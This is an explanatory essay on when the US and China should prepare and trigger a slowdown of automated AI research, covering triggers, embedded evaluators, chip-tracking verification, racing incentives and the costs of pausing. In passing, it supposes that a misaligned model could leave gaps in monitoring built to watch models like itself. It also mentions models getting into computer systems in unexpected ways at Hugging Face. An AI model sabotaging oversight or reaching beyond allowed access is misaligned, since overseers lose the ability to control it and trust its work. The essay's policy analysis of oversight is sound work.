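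MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, explain how to tell which preparations can wait. For instance, searching by hand for new drugs achieves little if AI will soon do it far faster. But work can't wait if the problem will arrive before AI can help with it, or if the work, like negotiating a treaty, might take years however good the AI is. It also can't wait if the opportunity will disappear. Almost everyone might accept limits on their power today, for example, while nobody knows who will end up with most of it.

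By this test, most of what a slowdown needs can't be left until AI automates research, though safety research that needs stronger models can wait. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the events of the last century happening ten times as fast, so that the Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours. Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, wrote that if the participants had had only 24 hours to decide, they would probably have taken a much riskier course.

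### Outsiders could miss the start

In August 2026, Epoch AI's independent benchmarks showed no recent speedup in AI capabilities, according to the Institute for Progress, a think tank. In November, METR, which had seen data on Anthropic's unreleased models, concluded that the company's progress had roughly doubled. Epoch AI and METR measured different things, but an official who relied on public benchmarks would have had little reason to act.

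MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest agreeing in advance on a trigger, such as the point when AI has automated half the labour of machine learning researchers. Without one, each advance may look too modest for people to agree that something serious has begun. Setting the threshold early also lets people debate it before they know whom it will hurt.

A trigger for slowing down only helps if people can tell when AI has reached it. Claude was already writing over 80% of Anthropic's code in May, but in August it led 26% of the company's AI research and development. Anthropic would therefore have passed a 50% trigger by May if the trigger measured code, but would still have been some way short of it in August if it measured research and development.

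Anthropic already has a written threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of its research. Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote in November that the company seemed to have crossed it (quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz). In a statement carried by ETV Bharat, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish promised the company's own analysis within weeks. A useful trigger for slowing down would therefore have to specify the measure, someone outside the company to judge it, and what happens once it is met.

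Embedded evaluators, who work inside a company with nearly the same access as staff, could be the judges. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had started to receive such access and would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and Accenture. In its separate November assessment, METR could at least disclose that Anthropic had removed evidence and whether any findings depended on that evidence. Governments could act on a warning from evaluators if they had agreed beforehand to trust the evaluators' judgement.

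OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November. One of them, Apollo Research, had already argued for this kind of access in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Apollo argues that tests on a finished model couldn't have caught the Hugging Face attack, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it wants to do the work, but the timing of the attack supports its argument.

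### Months are too short to build verification

To slow down together, the United States and China would each need a way to check on the other. *AI 2040: Plan A*, from July 2026, describes a method that doesn't rely on trust. *Introducing Plan A* explains that the method works by tracking chips, because only a few companies can design advanced AI chips and only a few factories can make them.

Both governments first order these companies to sell only to licensed customers, and send inspectors to make sure they comply. They then trace the chips that already exist. Most are in data centres that use as much electricity as a power plant produces, and sales records help locate many of the rest. The AI Futures Project estimates that the two countries could find 98.5% of existing chips. Finally, they move the chips they find into licensed data centres, where each side's auditors can check that monitoring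 equipment is in place and that nobody has tampered with it. Each government assumes that the other will cheat if it can, and relies on being able to see nearly everything that a large AI project would need.

Scott Alexander, who wrote *Introducing Plan A* and contributed to the scenario, says the monitoring technology would take one to two years to prepare. In *AI 2027*, superintelligence arrives only nine months after coding is automated. On that timeline, if the two governments waited until coding was automated to order the equipment, it would arrive after superintelligence, even if they agreed on everything else at once.

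AI would speed up the preparations too, as the usual reply points out, but only some of them. Carlsmith expects AI labour to help with monitoring, for example by improving ways to locate chips and measure how much people use them. But people would still have to install the equipment and inspect it. To use invented figures, if the equipment took 24 months and AI did the half spent on design ten times as fast, the total would fall only to about 13 months. Governments would also have to trust the AI that designed the equipment. A misaligned model could leave gaps in a system meant to monitor models like itself, and China might not accept equipment that an American model had designed.

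IFP wants the US government to start work on verification technology now. It proposes a consortium of companies and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that works with AI companies on testing. The consortium would set up shared hardware for testing the technology, offer prizes and build one fully verifiable data centre. IFP also recommends a CAISI budget of at least $84 million a year. That is less than a thousandth of what OpenAI and its partners planned to spend each year on Stargate, so cost is a poor reason to wait.

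### The people who gain from speed would decide

In *AI 2027*, the committee that votes on whether to slow down is made up of people who would lose power if AI development slowed. Similar people might make a real decision, and those who might object could have less influence by then. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that machine learning researchers can affect what companies do by refusing to work for them, but will lose most of this influence once AI can do their jobs.

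In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They asked for the ability to slow down, which people can support without agreeing on when to use it. IFP examined the letter's claims and found empirical support for the claim that companies are getting close to full automation. It considers it plausible that full automation would be dangerous, but says this is harder to measure. It also notes that the letter gives no specific justification for either claim.

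A hopeful reply is that more people will take the risk seriously as AI improves. Carlsmith thinks political will could change dramatically, and that people who dismiss international restraint are judging it too much by current politics. He repeats an example from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI, that the Allies mobilised 60 to 80 million people in the Second World War, to show how much governments can do once they recognise a threat. But the Allies could see who was attacking them, whereas the evidence that a model is misaligned may stay ambiguous.

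The response to the accidents of 2026 is a small test of this hope. At the end of September, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. Mascellino (2026) notes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the accord is voluntary, though Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to make it binding.

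On 3 December, officials and the companies agreed that each company would form an internal team and hire an outside auditor by the end of the year, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies also committed to minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. These controls are meant to stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways, as happened at Hugging Face. That is quick progress for a voluntary agreement, but each company hires its own auditor, and none of the commitments with announced dates limits the pace of research.

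Reporting laws could give the public and Congress an independent source of information. Chan and colleagues found that existing rules don't adequately cover the use of AI in internal research. IFP recommends that Congress require companies to report incidents, protect whistleblowers, and be open about how they manage the risks of automated research. Such a law would be useful even if AI never sped up research much, so there is little reason to delay it.

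Waiting for alarm to grow is also dangerous because, IFP warns, politicians who respond to public pressure without a plan could choose badly. IFP's example is a proposed ban on AI data centres, which would slow AI research but also stop people from using new computing power for medicine or safety work. Even if the public becomes frightened in time, the result depends on whether someone has already worked out what to do.

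### A promise to stop later is easy to make

A company that promises to slow down in two years gives up nothing now. When the time comes, it may be close to winning and have new reasons to continue. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause if its safeguards were inadequate, before the period when the pledge would have mattered most.

OpenAI's agreements with its assessors show a milder version of the problem. In September, Sam Altman promised to match Anthropic's plan for evaluators with employee-level access. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of assessors and expects their work to be valuable, but argues that the agreements don't meet that promise. OpenAI described the agreements as fulfilling its commitments under the White House accord and didn't mention Altman's pledge. They are only a first phase, so the company may still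 go further, but a promise to give evaluators access is much easier to keep than a promise to stop.

Governments break agreements too. *Introducing Plan A* mentions the nuclear deal with Iran, which lasted barely two years, and the START treaties between the United States and Russia, which lasted for decades before they collapsed.

One reply is that countries should make a binding deal before anyone knows who will win. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that a country would rather have a guaranteed 20% of the world's power and resources than a 20% chance of all of them. The United States and China could therefore both gain by promising now to respect each other's sovereignty and share the benefits of superintelligence. Once one of them has won, it no longer has a reason to offer this. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that making such a promise credible is very hard.

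According to Carlsmith, another reason for hope is that the danger of extinction could change the game Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe, in which each country does better by racing, whatever the other does. In Carlsmith's example, the chance of extinction is 50% if a country builds superintelligence first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if neither rushes.

Suppose, for illustration, that extinction is worth 0 to your country, winning 1, a rival's victory 0.5 and a shared outcome 0.75. If both countries hold back, they have a 90% chance of a shared outcome, which is worth about 0.68. If only your country rushes, the expected value is 0.5, so it has no reason to rush while the rival holds back. If the rival rushes, holding back is worth only 0.2, while rushing with an even chance of finishing first is worth 0.35. Each country does best by doing what the other does, so an agreement to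 hold back can last if each can see that the other is keeping it. But a government that insists its rival will never stop may rush for that reason, which gives the rival a reason to rush too.

Whether a government would keep the agreement also depends on how dangerous it thinks AI is. If it puts the risk of extinction at 5% when it rushes and 1% when nobody does, rushing alone is worth 0.95 to it and holding back about 0.74, so it would break the agreement even if its rival kept it. Verification wouldn't convince it that the danger is real, because verification only shows what the rival is doing.

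### Three answers to when the slowdown should begin

*AI 2040: Plan A* starts earliest of the plans that still aim to build superintelligence within a few decades. The two countries sign their agreement in the late 2020s, before an intelligence explosion. They jointly raise the permitted level of capability until the pause in the mid-2030s, and delay superintelligence until 2040.

The plan's weak point may be algorithms, which inspectors can't count as they count chips. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of performance has halved about every eight months. If a hidden project has a share s of the computing power of a leader that has stopped, and improves its algorithms at this rate, it draws level after

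8 × log₂(1/s) months

The table adds a case in which automated research doubles the rate.

| Hidden project's share of the leader's computing power | Time to draw level at the recent rate | Time at twice that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.2 years | 1.1 years |
| 1.5% | 4.0 years | 2.0 years |
| 1% | 4.4 years | 2.2 years |

The AI Futures Project estimates that a project using the missing 1.5% of chips would need more than ten years to become decisive. That estimate makes sense only if algorithms improve much more slowly than they do now. Progress might slow that much, because researchers with few chips can run few experiments. But in the second column, a pause that starts after automated research has sped up algorithms might last half as long, which is a reason not to wait.

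Commenters on the AI Futures Project's announcement disagreed about this point. One feared that researchers would find and publish an algorithm efficient enough to make AI superhuman on modest hardware, and wanted limits on publishing like those for nuclear weapons research. The project replied that the plan was already meant to slow work on algorithms, and that restricting speech would make it harder for the public to judge the risks. Another commenter, who had worked on the scenario, preferred to restrict the supply of chips and let algorithms improve. He thought this could often gain 15 to 30 years by itself.

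IFP wants the option of slowing down without committing to use it. The government would first specify which kinds of automated research are dangerous and set a threshold for how far each could go. If a company crossed a threshold, the government would encourage it to move chips and staff to safety research or to applications of existing models. IFP stresses that AI could still improve much faster under this policy than it does today.

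This has a political advantage, because someone who thinks an explosion is very unlikely can still accept a rule that applies only if one happens. It is also the closest of the three to "keep pace now, slow down later", so it depends most on people noticing the threshold in time and acting on it. IFP itself asks how much time policymakers would have to make a decision if progress stayed exponential.

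Researchers at MIRI want to stop before automated research begins. A treaty that Scher and colleagues proposed in 2025 aims only to halt progress, and would have both the United States and China as willing members. With a halt, governments would not need to recognise the critical period while it is happening, but they would have to give up the most while the evidence was still weak. The AI Futures Project includes a long halt in its scenario as an alternative called Plan S, which one of the scenario's authors told a commenter "might even be better than Plan A".

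Carlsmith doubts that a plan should consist only of stopping, because governments would be more likely to join an agreement that explained how development could resume, and because alignment researchers need real systems to study. He accepts that a simple halt could still be worthwhile if the danger were extreme.

### What restraint costs

The harm done by slowing down is the best argument against starting too early. Carlsmith begins with an ideal pause with no side effects. Each year, about 0.75% of the population would still die of diseases that a safe superintelligence could cure. He also assumes a 0.1% yearly chance of some other catastrophe that ends civilisation or permanently ruins its prospects. On these figures, another year of delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk from misaligned AI by at least 0.1 to 1 percentage points, depending on how much weight future generations get.

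If the first year of a pause lowered the risk from 20% to 15% (invented figures), it would easily pass this test. If the tenth year lowered it from 3% to 2.8%, it would pass only for someone who cared mostly about future generations. Carlsmith thinks that a few years would probably be worthwhile and decades might not be. Bostrom (2026), whom he cites, counts only people alive today and concludes that a pause should last a few years at most.

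The side effect of real pauses that worries Carlsmith most is the concentration of power. Within a country, a regulator can approve AI models without building any, just as aviation authorities approve planes. No neutral body could easily do this for both the United States and China. To judge whether an American model was safe, inspectors might need to know how it worked, and Chinese inspectors could pass that on to a secret project at home. Countries might avoid the problem by merging their AI projects, or one might become strong enough to impose its rules on everyone else. Either outcome would give a small group enormous power.

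Plan A avoids some of this by making the ideas behind new models public, but the leading country would then lose its advantage in algorithms. Carlsmith expects national security officials to find that very hard to accept. He also worries that democracies could lose their lead to authoritarian governments, and that checking for secret research on algorithms would require frightening levels of surveillance.

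Most of these drawbacks arise only when AI development is slowed. Preparing for a slowdown by developing monitoring equipment or agreeing on what would trigger it doesn't delay cures or slow companies, although equipment built to monitor data centres could later help a government control them.

### The talks between the United States and China

All three plans eventually need China's cooperation, or at least a way to restrain China. In September 2026, the US and Chinese governments agreed to hold regular talks on the risks and benefits of advanced AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official statements, which are nearly identical except that the White House uses the term "super intelligence" and Beijing uses "AI".

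Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, as The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports. His position has softened since September, when he said that the United States couldn't pause because China wouldn't. But sharing testing methods is much easier than letting a rival inspect data centres.

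When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi called for coordination to keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), a report in Chinese state media. Trump opposed global rules that he said could constrain the technology, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Bessent said afterwards that the two leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, as AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports. Such an agreement could prevent some terrible accidents, but it has no direct effect on how fast either country automates AI research.

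Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department had restricted remote access to certain advanced chips, and China objected. IFP recommends tighter chip controls to give the United States more time, and talks with China on managing rapid progress and preparing verification. The two may conflict, since China has less reason to cooperate with a government trying to hold it back. But *Introducing Plan A* argues that a country losing the race gains from an enforced tie, so the controls could also make China more willing to sign an agreement.

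The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports that a warm summit between the two leaders produced no major breakthrough, and that they are due to meet again in Miami in December. Even if Xi and Trump agreed there to develop Plan A's monitoring equipment, it would be ready between late 2027 and late 2028. According to IFP, leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic expect AI research to be fully automated by 2028.
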